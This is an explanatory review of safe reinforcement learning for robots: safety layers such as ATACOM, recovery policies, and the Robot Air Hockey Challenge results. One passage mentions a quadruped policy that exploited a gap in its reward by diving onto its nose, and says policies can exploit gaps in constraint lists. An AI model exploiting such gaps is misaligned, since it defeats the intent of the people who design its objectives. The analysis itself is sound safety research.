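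Estimating velocity from positions amplifies noise. If a sensor measures an obstacle's position 100 times a second with a typical error of 1 millimetre, the velocity calculated from two successive measurements has a typical error of 0.14 m/s. Comparing measurements taken 0.1 seconds apart reduces this error to 0.014 m/s, but the result is an average over that tenth of a second, during which the obstacle may have turned. A safety layer could instead treat every obstacle as if it were heading straight for the robot at full speed. It would need no velocity measurements, but the robot would have to keep far away even from obstacles moving in other directions.

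Exact velocities weren't enough to prevent violations once the obstacles were as fast as the robot. Liu and colleagues explain that several obstacles could then approach from different sides, leaving no command that avoided them all. In that case, ATACOM can return only a compromise.

A single obstacle can cause the same problem if it is faster than the robot. Suppose the cart can reverse at no more than 1 m/s and a person walks towards it at 1.4 m/s. When the person is more than 0.2 metres away, the cart can satisfy the barrier condition by reversing. Closer than that, it would have to reverse faster than it can. The person reaches the cart half a second after passing the 0.2-metre mark, even though the layer has followed its formula at every step.

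Liu and colleagues suggest designing better constraints with *reachability analysis*, which calculates in advance where the robot and the obstacles could go. This is how the shield on the six-cell grid flagged the dead end as dangerous before the opponent was near it. But the result depends on what the engineer assumes about the obstacles. If an obstacle is 50% faster than the robot and can move freely, it can always catch the robot on an open floor. Every state then counts as unsafe, and the analysis is useless. If the engineer knows that the obstacles move in circles, many of these states turn out to be safe.

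Thumm and Althoff's shield avoids this problem with a weaker guarantee. Their robot arm only has to stop before people can touch it, rather than get away from them. This works well for an arm on a table, but not for a drone or a walking humanoid, which can't simply stop its motors.

### Learning which states lead to violations

If nobody can calculate the doomed states, the robot can try to learn them. Günster, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extend ATACOM in this way. Their version, D-ATACOM, still uses a known model of how the robot moves, but it replaces the fixed constraint with a prediction of future violations:

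V(s) = E[Σ γᵗ max(k(sₜ), 0)]

V(s) adds up how far the robot will exceed its limits from state s onwards, with later violations counting less. If V(s) is 0, the current policy won't break the constraint from there. A doomed state has a positive V(s) even though k(s) is still negative.

The predicted violation can be wrong, so Günster and colleagues train a neural network to estimate both its mean and its uncertainty. They then limit the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst outcomes. For the worst 10% of a normal distribution, the CVaR is the mean plus about 1.75 standard deviations. If the network predicts a total violation of 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.01, the safety layer uses about 0.038. The robot therefore stays further from states whose consequences the network can't predict well.

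This method does not guarantee that k(s) ≤ 0 at every time step, which Günster and colleagues argue is impossible to enforce in a random environment. The limit can't be exactly zero because the network always predicts a slightly positive violation. They therefore adjust the limit during training to keep measured violations near a small allowed amount.

The network also needs examples of failure. As the robot gets safer, it collects fewer of them, and new data would displace the old ones in the training memory. The researchers therefore store unsafe experiences separately and include some in every training batch, to keep the network from becoming too optimistic. This is reasonable in a simulator, but on a physical robot each of those examples would be a real violation.

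Günster and colleagues report that D-ATACOM was safer during training than the methods they compared it with, and performed as well or better at the end. It explored more cautiously and learned more slowly when the best policy stayed within the constraints anyway, but was faster and safer when the reward conflicted with the constraints.

### Dangers missing from the constraints

A safety layer enforces only the constraints it is given. The air hockey competition had 35 constraints, with 14 on joint positions, 14 on joint speeds, 5 on the mallet's position, 2 on the height of the elbow and wrist, and none on the mallet's orientation.

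The mallet's unpowered joint let it flip over, for example when the arm lifted it, so a robot could satisfy all 35 constraints with its mallet upside down. The organisers list mallet flipping among the minor problems in the matches on the physical robots. The extra safety layer could reset the arm after a flip but couldn't undo the violation.

The humanoid that fell in every filtered run of the fast-walking test had a more serious version of this problem, because its filter had no limit for loss of balance.

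Even a listed constraint can describe the danger badly. To avoid a person, a robot needs a formula for how far away they are. Liu compares two options in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, a set of slides on ATACOM and related methods. Simple shapes such as spheres are quick to calculate but fit complicated bodies poorly. A sphere around a standing 1.7-metre-tall person has a radius of 0.85 metres, so it blocks more than half a metre of empty space on either side of them. A neural network can learn the body's actual shape, but it can be badly wrong for positions far from its training data.

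Liu and his co-workers combined the two approaches. Their method uses the network close to the body and, further away, gradually switches to the distance from a central point. Liu still lists as a limitation that the method needs training data covering many human and robot movements. If the data contains only standing people, for instance, the robot may misjudge the distance to someone kneeling to pick up a tool.

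D-ATACOM learns the constraint but can still miss dangers, because its network predicts future values of k, which a person still has to define. If k doesn't count a flipped mallet as a violation, the robot won't learn that flipping the mallet is unsafe, however often it does so.

Learning also makes it harder to find missing constraints in advance. Engineers can test a safety layer with one policy and find no problems, but the next policy may move the robot in ways that the first never did. The A1 robot learned to dive onto its nose because of a gap in its reward that its designers hadn't expected, and a policy can exploit gaps in a list of constraints in the same way. If the policy has also learned to rely on the layer to avoid obstacles, it may do nothing to avoid one that the layer's constraints don't cover.

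According to Liu's slides, engineers have to define ATACOM's constraints in advance and check them carefully for each task. They can add a constraint when they discover a new danger, but each addition leaves the robot with fewer permitted commands and makes it more likely to reach several limits at once. A seven-jointed arm that reaches more than seven limits at once no longer meets the conditions of the proof.

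## Can a physical robot go on learning without breaking its constraints?

Most of the physical robots described so far had finished learning before anyone measured their safety. Mestres and colleagues transferred finished policies to their humanoid and drone, and Muraccioli and colleagues filtered the commands of fixed policies. If a robot keeps learning on hardware, every update produces a policy that nobody has tested.

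### An air hockey policy that missed the goal

Liu and colleagues let a physical Kuka arm learn for about 24 hours with ATACOM, the safety layer that builds limits into the robot's actions. The arm had first learned in simulation to hit an air hockey puck into the opponent's goal, and it scored on 87% of its attempts. On the real table, the same policy scored on 12%. It could still hit the puck hard, but scoring requires a precise direction, and the real arm and puck moved slightly differently than in the simulator. An error of 3 degrees moves a puck about 8 centimetres sideways over 1.5 metres.

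Learning from scratch on the real table would have taken too long. The simulated training lasted 3 million time steps, about 17 hours of movement at 50 commands a second. The researchers estimate that it would take more than 100 hours on the real robot, including puck resets. They therefore took the policy trained in the simulator and continued training it on the real robot. A second robot arm with a vacuum gripper put the puck back after each attempt, and the Kuka arm completed 3,000 episodes, or one every 29 seconds.

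Alongside the policy, the soft actor-critic algorithm trains a *value function*, a network that estimates how much reward will follow an action. The algorithm then adjusts the policy towards actions with high estimates. The value function had learned in simulation that certain hits score, but most of them missed on the real table. Liu and colleagues warn that if training continues as before, the real data ruins the estimates and the policy quickly gets worse. They first ran the unchanged policy for 100 episodes and used the data to retrain only the value function.

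They also changed the algorithm in several ways:

- It updated the networks after each episode instead of after each time step, which left more computing time for choosing actions.
- It used a *Huber loss*, which limits the influence of outliers such as faulty measurements. With the threshold set to 1, an error of 10 counts as 9.5, compared with 50 under half the squared error.
- It learned in smaller steps, at a third of the learning rate used in simulation.
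- It gradually lowered the target for the policy's randomness. If the noise is Gaussian and equal across the seven joints, the change roughly halves it.

Even so, the policy was worse after 500 episodes than at the start, because the value function still needed more real data. A safety layer is particularly useful when this happens. ATACOM's limits don't depend on how good the policy is, so a worse policy should miss more goals but shouldn't hit the table more often.

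After 3,000 episodes, the arm scored on 71% of its attempts, and its success rate was still rising. A planning program used for comparison scored on 30%. Each evaluation had 100 attempts, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. But uneven air flow made the puck drift, especially on the right side of the table, and learning could correct for this while the planner didn't adapt. The planner was also designed for speed, and its shots averaged 1.23 m/s, compared with 0.97 m/s for the learned policy.

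### Were the training episodes safe?

Liu and colleagues describe their method as the first to improve a real robot's performance "while ensuring safety at every timestep". Their evidence is a plot of the largest violation in each evaluation, held every 500 episodes. These violations stayed close to zero, but the paper doesn't report the number or size of any violations during the 3,000 training episodes.

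The training episodes could have been less safe than the evaluations, because the robot explored during training and the paper doesn't say whether it also explored during evaluation. After fine-tuning began, the evaluations also covered only six policies, while the algorithm produced a new one after almost every episode.

However, ATACOM's proof applies to any action the policy might choose, so violations in training and evaluation should have the same causes, such as delays and tracking errors. The evaluations are therefore better evidence about training than they would be for a method that relies on penalties. At the simulated arm's violation rate of 0.1%, the real arm would have broken a constraint in about three of its 3,000 training episodes. The policy already received the joint angles at every step, so the researchers could have checked most of the constraints with little extra work.

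Another way to protect training episodes is to check a whole movement before the robot starts it. In *Bridging the gap between Learning-to-plan, Motion Primitives and Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kicki, Tateo and colleagues (2024) trained a network to plan complete air hockey shots. Their training discourages violations only in the network's average plan, so the random variations tried during training may still break constraints. They suggest that a robot learning on hardware could skip plans with large violations. They used the method on a real air hockey robot only after training in simulation.

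### Letting a recovery policy take over

*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* reports falls during training. The researchers let a learning policy control a four-legged Unitree A1 until the robot came close to falling, when a *recovery policy* took over to steady it. The switch happened if the robot's body was lower than 20 centimetres or higher than 30, tilted more than 15 degrees, or moved or rolled sideways too fast. Each time step under the recovery policy reduced the learner's reward, which encouraged it to avoid near-falls.

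In two of the three tasks, the robot learned from scratch, meaning that its network started with random weights. It learned to walk with 34% less energy, and to walk with its feet 41% closer together, without a fall or a manual reset. But the robot could already trot, and a conventional controller calculated the motor torques. The network adjusted only a few settings, such as how often the robot stepped and where it put its feet.

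For the third task, balancing on two legs, the researchers fine-tuned a policy from simulation. The robot fell fewer than five times and learned to make up to four jumps in a row, compared with two before.

The share of time steps controlled by the recovery policy shows how much of this safety came from the learner. In the energy-saving task, that share fell from 20% to almost zero. In the balancing task, it fell only from 82.5% to 67.5%. The recovery policy was still in control most of the time, so the low number of falls in that task reflects the recovery policy more than what the robot learned.

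The real robot also used a simpler method than the one the paper proposes. The full method predicts whether the learner would soon need the recovery policy again, and returns control to the learner only if it wouldn't. In simulated training for the narrow gait, predicting 20 steps ahead reduced falls from 551 to 204 in about 13,600 attempts. The prediction took too much computing time on the real robot, so the researchers turned it off and ran the recovery policy for one second each time.

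They also adjusted the limits that trigger a takeover by the recovery policy on the real A1, using a policy that moved at random. The reported total excludes any falls during that stage. For the recovery policy, a conventional controller worked better on the real robot than a neural network trained in simulation, possibly because the conventional controller had fewer settings that could be wrong.

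### Tuning a few settings with a Gaussian process

If a robot already has a working controller, it may need to learn only a few settings, such as how strongly a drone corrects an error in its position. A *Gaussian process* is a statistical model that can predict the result of an untested setting and how uncertain that prediction is. The uncertainty is small near settings the robot has already tried and grows further away. *Safe Bayesian optimisation* uses these predictions and their uncertainty to test only settings that are very likely to be safe.

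Suppose a drone must not overshoot its target position by more than 30 centimetres. With its correction strength set to 2.0, it overshoots by 10 centimetres. At 2.3, the model predicts an overshoot of 14 ± 8 centimetres, so the drone can test that setting. At 2.8, the model predicts 20 ± 18 centimetres, so the overshoot could reach 38 centimetres and the drone can't test that setting yet. But testing 2.3 also provides information about 2.8. If the test reduces the uncertainty at 2.8 to ± 8 centimetres and the prediction stays at 20, the drone can test 2.8 next.

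The method needs at least one setting known to be safe and an assumption about how quickly results can change between settings. If the drone suddenly becomes unstable at a setting of 2.25, a model based on gradual changes may classify 2.3 as safe, and trying it could crash the drone.

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, note that safe Bayesian optimisation has worked on real systems but is limited to a few parameters. With 20 values per parameter, three parameters have 8,000 combinations, while ten have about 10 trillion. The air hockey policy had tens of thousands of weights. Wendl and colleagues also point out that the method typically ignores how one state leads to the next. It treats an entire flight as a single test, so it can't identify a particular moment in the flight as dangerous.

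### A race car that learns its own model

Wendl and colleagues' own method, SOOPER, can train a whole policy. It needs a cautious *prior policy* that is already safe, for example one from a simulator or recorded data. Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the robot takes that action and then follows the prior policy. Suppose the limit is 15 and the cost so far is 6. If the estimate is 7, the total is 13 and the robot may take the action. If the estimate is 10, the total is 16 and the prior policy takes over.

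SOOPER resembles the A1's recovery policy, but it uses a learned model to decide when a prior policy should take over. It also trains the robot's policy inside that model, ending each simulated episode when the prior policy would take over, so that the robot learns to need fewer interventions. Wendl and colleagues prove that the expected cost stays within its limit throughout learning with high probability, and report that hardware tests support this.

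In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) reused their hardware set-up, in which a small remote-controlled race car has to reach a target without hitting tyres in its way. The car receives 60 commands a second, and both the motors and the motion capture system respond with a delay. The researchers first collected 25,000 time steps (about seven minutes) of real driving with a policy that was safe but slow to earn reward. They trained their models on this data, then let the car learn for 75 episodes, and repeated the experiment three times.

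The method trains five neural networks to predict how the car moves, and looks for a policy that meets the cost limit according to all of them. Suppose the limit is 15 and the networks predict costs of 4, 6, 5, 7 and 18 for a new policy. The average is only 8, but the method rejects the policy because one prediction exceeds the limit. When the researchers used the average instead, the car had higher costs during training. When all five predictions had to meet the limit, the method improved on the original policy and stayed within the limit, according to the paper.

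"Safe" has a weak meaning here, because the limit applies to the expected cost of an episode. The cost is the kinetic energy the car loses in collisions, and the researchers set the limit high enough to allow light contact with the tyres. They report the cost after each episode as an average over the three runs, so the average could be within the limit even if the car had a heavy collision in one run.

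Vignola and colleagues also prove a safety guarantee, but it doesn't cover the race car. The proof uses Gaussian processes, which are impractical for so much data because the computing time grows with the cube of the number of data points. It also requires enough random models that at least one is probably close to the truth. If p is the probability that a single model is close enough, and δ is the accepted risk that none is, the number of models M has to satisfy

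M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p)

The car's state consists of seven numbers. If a random model had a 20% chance of being close enough on each, it would be close enough on all seven about once in 78,000 attempts. For 95% confidence, M would then have to be about 234,000, whereas the car used five networks. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be very large, but found that far fewer models are enough in practice. In their simulated tests with Gaussian processes, 30 models prevented all violations in most versions.

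### Pouring, placing and assembling

Tasks that involve contact are good candidates for learning on hardware because contact forces are hard to simulate. Researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) trained a policy directly on a real seven-jointed arm (Padalkar, Quere and colleagues, 2024, *Guiding real-world reinforcement learning for in-contact manipulation tasks with Shared Control Templates*). An engineer first writes a *template*, which describes the known parts of the task and the limits that the arm must respect. For pouring, a template could keep the bottle's neck above the cup and let the policy decide only how far to tilt the bottle. The robot then has much less to learn and fewer ways to cause damage.

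Padalkar and colleagues report that the arm learned to pour in 65 episodes (16 minutes) and to place a clamp on a grid in 75 episodes (17 minutes). They claim "strong safety guarantees". An earlier paper on pouring, *Guiding Reinforcement Learning with Shared Control Templates* (2023), makes the clearest claim about violations. It found that the method learned without breaking constraints in simulation, but its claim for the real arm is about speed.

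Writing a template takes expertise, so Padalkar's dissertation, *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), derives much of the required knowledge from human demonstrations. The variation between demonstrations also determines how much the robot explores. If every person holds the bottle at the same height but tilts it at a different speed, the robot will mostly experiment with the speed. A later version uses smoother exploration to avoid sudden accelerations. According to the dissertation, these methods reduced spills, collisions and contact forces compared with standard reinforcement learning, which is a weaker claim than that no violations occurred.

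In *SHaRe-RL* (2025), an operator demonstrates an industrial assembly task and corrects the robot during training, while adaptive force limits keep contact gentle. The operator's interventions are part of the teaching, so their number is a poor measure of how often the robot was in danger.

### What each robot needed to know

| Task | Starting point | Learning on hardware | Safety method | Reported violations | Human interventions |
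|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air hockey (Liu and colleagues) | Policy from simulation | 3,000 episodes, about 24 hours | ATACOM | Near zero in evaluations, no figures for training | No count; a second arm reset the puck |
| Two walking gaits (*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*) | Random network, working leg controller | 45 and 29 minutes | Recovery policy | No falls | No manual resets |
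| Two-leg balance (same paper) | Policy from simulation | 28 minutes | Recovery policy | Fewer than 5 falls | No count |
| Race car (Vignola and colleagues) | About 7 minutes of real driving data | 75 episodes, three runs | Cost limit in five learned models | Average cost within a limit that allows light contact | No count |
| Pouring and clamp placement (Padalkar and colleagues) | Hand-written template | 16 and 17 minutes | Limits in the template | "Strong safety guarantees" | No count in the abstract |

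The times in the table aren't a fair measure of how fast the methods learn, because the robots had different amounts left to learn. The pouring arm had to learn only what its template didn't specify, while the air hockey arm had to correct a complete policy for seven joints.

People had solved much of the safety problem before any of these robots started learning, and what they supplied determines where each method can be used. ATACOM needs an accurate model of the arm and, in this case, 21 constraints written by hand, though it can start without a safe policy. The race car needed a safe policy to collect its first data, but not equations of motion. The A1 needed a controller that could reliably rescue it, which is easier to build for a four-legged robot than a two-legged one.

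None of these robots learned for longer than about a day. Liu and colleagues want robots to keep adapting as their motors wear out and their surroundings change, which would take months. The knowledge the safety method relies on could also become outdated in that time. If a worn joint can no longer reach its top speed, ATACOM would command speeds that the arm can't deliver, the same error that caused violations in simulation. The policy could learn to compensate for the worn joint, but the safety layer uses a fixed model, so an engineer would have to remeasure the joint and update the model.

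## What happens when two learned robots play against each other?

The robots in the previous section practised alone. In a match, each action starts from the state in which the last one ended, and that state depends partly on the other robot. The most detailed record of such matches comes from the Robot Air Hockey Challenge, which Liu, Günster and colleagues organised for NeurIPS 2023, a large machine learning conference.

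### The competition

Two seven-jointed Kuka arms face each other across an air hockey table, each with a mallet. Teams developed their programs in an ideal simulation, but the organisers evaluated them in a version altered to imitate reality. There, the arm didn't behave quite as its model predicted, measurements were noisy, disturbances pushed the puck off course, and the tracking system sometimes lost the puck. Teams could test their program in this version once a day and download the data, much as if they had limited access to a real robot.

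According to the organisers' slides, *Robot Air Hockey Challenge* (2023), 47 teams registered, 11 qualified and 7 entered the tournament. The qualifying stage tested hitting, defending and preparing the puck separately. The tournament was still in simulation, and each program played every opponent once in each of two rounds, in 15-minute matches. The organisers then ran the top three teams' programs on the physical arms.

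### What an opponent adds

The two arms can't easily collide, because neither can reach the strip across the middle of the table. The opponent affects a robot's safety through the puck, and none of the 35 constraints involves the opponent.

The puck can move faster when two learned robots play against each other. Jankowski, Marić and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling Contact Planning for Fast Trajectory Optimization in Robot Air Hockey*, later measured shots by the winning team's method on a real table. Shots from the most aggressive version averaged 2.37 m/s at the goal line. At that speed, the puck travels more than 9 centimetres during the system's 40-millisecond delay, so a defending arm has to move abruptly and close to its speed limits.

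A learned opponent can also create situations that the robot hasn't trained for. *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Orsula, 2024) describes the program of SpaceR, the team that came second. Orsula trained one version only against the organisers' standard program and another by *self-play*, in which a robot plays against earlier copies of itself. He added the current policy to a pool of up to 25 opponents every 1,000 episodes, and chose the robot's opponent at random from the pool for each episode. The version without self-play beat the standard program by an average of 14.5 goals to 0.1, and the self-play version beat it by 6.1 to 0.2. But the version without self-play lost to the self-play version by 14.3 to 0.7.

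Those figures measure skill, but the tournament results suggest that violations also depend on the opponent. Teams couldn't change their programs during a round, yet in the second round SpaceR's program received 7 penalty points against a weak team called AJoy and 94 against AiRLIHockey, the eventual winner. In the first round, it received 25 and 151 against the same two teams. SpaceR's program switched to a riskier style when it was losing, which may explain part of the difference. A penalty total against one opponent can therefore be a poor predictor of the total against another.

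### Skill and safety in the qualifying stage

The organisers describe the qualifying score as the average success rate over the three subtasks, but the published scores match a weighted average, with 40% each for hitting and defending and 20% for preparing. Under the scoring rules described earlier, an entry with up to 500 penalty points counted as "deployable".

| Program | Score | Penalty points | Rating |
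|---|---|---|---|
| AiRLIHockey | 73.8 | 327.5 | Deployable |
| Air-HocKIT | 66.2 | 341 | Deployable |
| RL3_polimi | 41.0 | 920 | Improvable |
| GXU-LIPE | 37.1 | 475.5 | Deployable |
| SpaceR | 34.4 | 221 | Deployable |
| ATACOM baseline | 27.8 | 33 | Deployable |
| Kalash Jain | 9.5 | 0 | Deployable |

The safest programs were also among the least skilled. The ATACOM baseline, which the organisers supplied, received a tenth of the winner's penalty points but scored in only 18% of its hitting episodes, compared with 55% for the winner. Kalash Jain's program received no penalty points but also scored no goals. However, AiRLIHockey outperformed GXU-LIPE on both measures, so greater skill didn't always come with less safety.

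AiRLIHockey's program used little learning. *AiRLIHockey* (Jankowski, Marić and Calinon, 2024) describes a planner that calculates mallet movements 50 times a second within limits on the joints, the table height and the walls. A network trained to imitate the results of slower calculations quickly chooses the angle of each shot. The program still received far more penalty points for hitting than for defending, probably because the planner always aimed for the highest mallet speed at contact that the joint limits allow, which left little margin for errors in its model.

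RL3_polimi had the third-highest score, but its 920 penalty points put it below every deployable program in the ranking. Nearly all the penalties came from the hitting and preparing tasks. In the defending task, the team used a neural network with ATACOM, which succeeded in 61.6% of episodes and received only 1.5 penalty points in 1,000 episodes. The ATACOM baseline succeeded in 36.1% with 33 points, so the safety layer didn't make such a low success rate unavoidable. RL3_polimi first had to adapt ATACOM because the simpler version, which controls joint speeds, kept breaking the speed limits. The team had the policy choose accelerations within a narrow range instead.

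### Matches decided by penalty points

A program with more than 135 penalty points in a match was "non-deployable". In the published results, such a program always lost to an opponent below that limit, whatever the score. If both programs exceeded the limit, the match was a draw. This changed the outcome of 13 of the 36 matches, and in nine of those, the program that was behind on the scoreboard won.

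GXU-LIPE scored 92 goals and conceded 49, but it exceeded the penalty-point limit in every match and never won. AJoy scored 10 goals and conceded 357, but it won five matches because its opponents had too many penalty points, including one in which it was outscored 57 to 2. AJoy's qualifying results for hitting and defending exactly match those of the ATACOM baseline, so the team probably used that program for both.

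AJoy's penalty total was low partly because it did very little. If the puck stayed on a robot's side for more than 15 seconds, the robot committed a fault, and every three faults gave the opponent a point. AJoy lost one match to SpaceR by 17 to 0, although SpaceR scored only two goals. The other 15 points required at least 45 faults, so the puck must have been on AJoy's side for more than 11 of the match's 15 minutes.

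Some teams lost matches because of a faulty *high-level policy*, the part of a program that decides which skill to use. Air-HocKIT trained five networks for different kinds of hitting, defending and preparing, and used hand-written rules to switch between them. Switching is risky even if each network is safe in the situations it trained for. For example, a defending network that learned to start from rest may not have learned to brake if it takes over while the mallet is moving at 1 m/s towards the edge of the table. Air-HocKIT therefore returned the arm to its starting posture before each switch.

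The organisers blame a faulty implementation for Air-HocKIT's penalties in the first round, but don't describe the fault. The program outscored its opponents in four of five matches, but penalties turned two of those wins into draws and one into a defeat, which cost the team seven tournament points. It finished third, one point behind SpaceR. Its penalties ranged from 93.5 to 358 per match in the first round. After a repair, they ranged from 3 to 17 in the second, and the team lost only to AiRLIHockey.

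RL3_polimi had a similar problem. It received between 196 and 321 penalty points in each first-round match, and between 44 and 95 in each second-round match. Its program also returned the arm to a home position between tasks, using a separate policy that the team trained starting from the states in which the other tasks had ended.

AiRLIHockey won all 11 of its matches, though it received between 54 and 78 penalty points in each, above the tournament's "deployable" limit of 45. In practice, only the limit of 135 affected match results.

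### Which simulated faults mattered most

The organisers also tested programs from the qualifying stage with one simulated fault at a time. Their slides give the average success rate as a share of each program's success in the ideal simulator:

| Fault | Hit | Defend | Prepare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate arm model | 100% | 99% | 97% |
| Noisy measurements | 97% | 97% | 95% |
| Disturbed puck | 92% | 88% | 92% |
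| Lost puck tracking | 91% | 82% | 92% |
| All faults together | 75% | 71% | 79% |

Noise mattered little because most teams filtered their measurements. Losing track of the puck was worse, because the simulator then kept sending the robot the puck's last position and a speed of zero, even though the puck might be heading for the robot's goal. Air-HocKIT used a *Kalman filter*, which combines measurements with a prediction of the puck's movement, to estimate where the puck had gone.

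Hitting was the most sensitive task according to the organisers' paper, but in the slides the average fell furthest for defending. With all faults active, the worst-affected program kept only 40% of its normal success in defence. Individual results varied a lot, and one program hit successfully 1.73 times as often when disturbances moved the puck. The organisers suggest that the puck may have drifted into areas where the policy performed better. Low success rates also exaggerate such ratios, because a program that normally succeeds in 10% of episodes would need only about seven more successes per hundred episodes to reach 1.73.

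This experiment measured task success, not constraint violations. A robot that misses the puck may break no constraint, while a fault that hardly affects scoring could still push the mallet into the table. An inaccurate arm model barely affected success, but Air-HocKIT found that its simulated and observed movements differed by up to 1 centimetre, half the permitted error in the mallet's height.

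### The matches on the physical arms

The organisers put a safety layer of their own between each program and its arm. It worked as follows:

1. Encoders and cameras supplied the state of the arm, mallet and puck, and the team's program requested a position and speed for each joint.
2. The layer checked whether the requested movement would hit the table surface or its edges.
3. It also checked whether the arm could reach the required speed and acceleration.
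4. It adjusted the joint angles to keep the mallet at table height.
5. It turned the request into a short planned movement, and a controller calculated the motor torques while correcting for disturbances.
6. If the mallet flipped over, the layer reset that arm and let the program resume.
7. In other dangerous situations, which were less frequent, the organisers' system paused the game and returned both arms to their starting positions.

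Steps 6 and 7 need a referee, or at least an opponent that can be stopped. A robot can't stop a moving forklift in this way. An arm also can't defend its goal while it recovers from a flip, so a program that often triggers the layer is likely to concede more goals.

The organisers recorded two full games. They list mallet flips and false goal detections as minor issues, and report that most goals followed a mistake in controlling or defending the puck. They don't say how often the mallet flipped or how often the safety layer corrected a command. The physical robots avoided serious damage with this layer, but the games don't show how safe the programs would have been without it.

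Every team performed considerably worse on the real arms than in simulation, even after the organisers had tuned the programs by hand. The real games didn't count towards the ranking because the programs needed so much tuning and engineering help from the organisers. The organisers still conclude that their altered simulator "closely predicts" results on the real robot, but two games are limited evidence for such a strong claim.

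The later test by Jankowski, Marić and colleagues gives better figures for hitting, though without an opponent. Each method took 100 shots. The accuracy of a policy trained with ATACOM fell from 90% in simulation to 13% on the real table without retraining, and that of the most accurate version of the winning team's method fell from 93% to 78%. The most aggressive version could choose a shot only if its model predicted at least a 50% chance of scoring. It scored on 61% of its shots in simulation but 31% on the real table. A limit on the probability of a collision could fail in the same way, because the planner can check it only against its own model. The researchers didn't report data on violations.

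### Do penalties fail outside the training conditions?

The organisers conclude that a policy trained with penalties for violations can be safe in familiar situations but "may fail catastrophically" in unfamiliar ones. They recommend building knowledge of the robot into the program instead.

The best support for this comes from the RL3_polimi team. Its hitting program was a formula with four numbers that a learning algorithm tuned, using a reward that penalized violations. The team found that tiny changes to these numbers could greatly increase violations, so settings that were just acceptable in the ideal simulator could easily fail in the altered one. The hitting program received 920 penalty points, while the team's ATACOM policy for defending received 1.5.

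But hitting also requires faster movements than defending, and the two programs differed in more than their safety method. The team's general reward formula included penalties for the ATACOM policy as well. The comparison is therefore better evidence that a safety layer helps than that penalties caused the violations. Testing the organisers' claim directly would require counting each program's violations in both the ideal and the altered simulator, then comparing the increase for programs that relied on penalties with the increase for the others.

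Air-HocKIT's results suggest the opposite. In the second round, its learned networks received at most 17 penalty points per match, while AiRLIHockey's planner, which had its limits built in, received at least 66. The organisers say Air-HocKIT built safety into its rewards, but the formulas in their appendix contain no explicit penalty for breaking a constraint. The team had also used recorded data to correct the masses, friction and controller settings in its simulator. The altered version may therefore have become familiar to its policies, in which case the result is compatible with the organisers' claim. The result still shows that a learned program can have fewer violations than an engineered one.

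The organisers acknowledge that their sample is small. They describe only four teams' methods in detail, and those teams also differed in experience, computing methods and code quality. Even if the safety method made no difference, each team would still have a one in four chance of coming last. The competition gives a plausible reason to distrust penalties in unfamiliar situations, but it can't show how much the penalties contributed to the violations.

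### Football, table tennis and boxing

Two robots playing football come within reach of each other. In *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues (2023) trained policies in simulation and then had two physical humanoids play one against one. Each robot was 51 centimetres tall and weighed 3.5 kilograms, so a fall did less damage than it would to a full-sized humanoid.

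The researchers expected falls and trained a separate policy for getting up before they started self-play. With the finished policy, the robot got up in 0.93 seconds on average, compared with 2.52 seconds with the manufacturer's routine. In all 50 trials that began on the floor, the physical robot got up and kicked the ball. To limit damage, the researchers covered the pitch with rubber tiles and fitted bumpers to the robots' chests and backs. They also replaced the hook-shaped forearms, which sometimes snagged on the robot's own cables.

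Even so, performance deteriorated quickly as hip joints came loose and joint encoders lost their calibration, and the robots needed regular maintenance. A program that checks joint limits relies on those encoders, so it can miss violations when they are out of calibration.

The reward penalized interfering with the opponent. In a separate test, the physical robot walked around an opponent standing between it and the ball in all 10 trials. Ten trials without a collision are still consistent with a collision rate of up to 26%, and a stationary opponent is much easier to avoid than one chasing the same ball.

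In *HITTER* (2025), two humanoids with the same policy sustained table tennis rallies without human control. When people threw balls towards one of these robots, it returned 24 of 26. The table between the players removes most of the danger of a collision, but each robot still has to keep its balance while it swings.

A robot's own movements can also interrupt a game. *Robot Air Hockey* (Chuck, Qi and colleagues, 2024) describes another air hockey system, built around a single UR5e arm. Jittery or twisting movements could trigger the arm's built-in emergency stop, so the researchers adjusted the rewards to discourage such movements. The system supports two-player matches only in its simplest simulator, which doesn't model the arm.

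Boxing is harder to reconcile with the usual constraints. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) includes a game in which two simulated humanoids try to inflict more damage than they receive. *RoboStriker* (2026) warns that self-play with unrestricted motor commands often collapses because humanoids are fragile, so its boxers choose from a learned range of movements. A rule against touching the opponent would make boxing impossible, so an engineer would have to limit the force of each blow, as in the handover experiment. The robot would also need limits on where it may hit, because a blow harmless to the torso could break a camera.

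## What happens when a learned robot plays against people?

When an air hockey arm got into a dangerous situation, the organisers' system could pause the game and send both arms back to their starting positions. A human opponent can't be reset, and may also reach across the playing area or walk around it. The matches covered here are table tennis, where the table helps keep the players apart.

In *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis*, D'Ambrosio, Abeyruwan and colleagues (2024) tested a Google DeepMind robot against 29 people, from beginners to tournament players. Sony's robot Ace, described in the Nature paper *Outplaying Elite Table Tennis Players with an Autonomous Robot* (Dürr, El Gheche and colleagues, 2026), played stronger opponents in April 2025. Ace's "elite" opponents had each played for over ten years and trained an average of 20 hours a week, according to *Robotics*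 (2026), Nature Asia's press release about the paper.

| Robot | Opponents | Matches won by the robot |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, 2024 | Beginners | 7 of 7 |
| DeepMind, 2024 | Intermediate players | 6 of 11 |
| DeepMind, 2024 | Advanced players | 0 of 11 |
| Ace, April 2025 | Elite players | 3 of 5 |
| Ace, April 2025 | Professionals | 0 of 2 |

These results measure how well the robots played, but don't show how often a robot came close to hitting the table, itself or a person.

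### How DeepMind's robot learned from people

DeepMind's robot is a six-jointed arm mounted on two rails, which carry it up to 4 metres sideways and 2 metres towards or away from the table. D'Ambrosio and colleagues trained all its movements in simulation, but used people to find out which balls it needed to practise:

1. They recorded 40 minutes of people playing each other, plus 480 balls from a throwing machine, and calculated each ball's initial position, speed and spin.
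2. In the simulator, they trained policies to return these balls, with small random changes.
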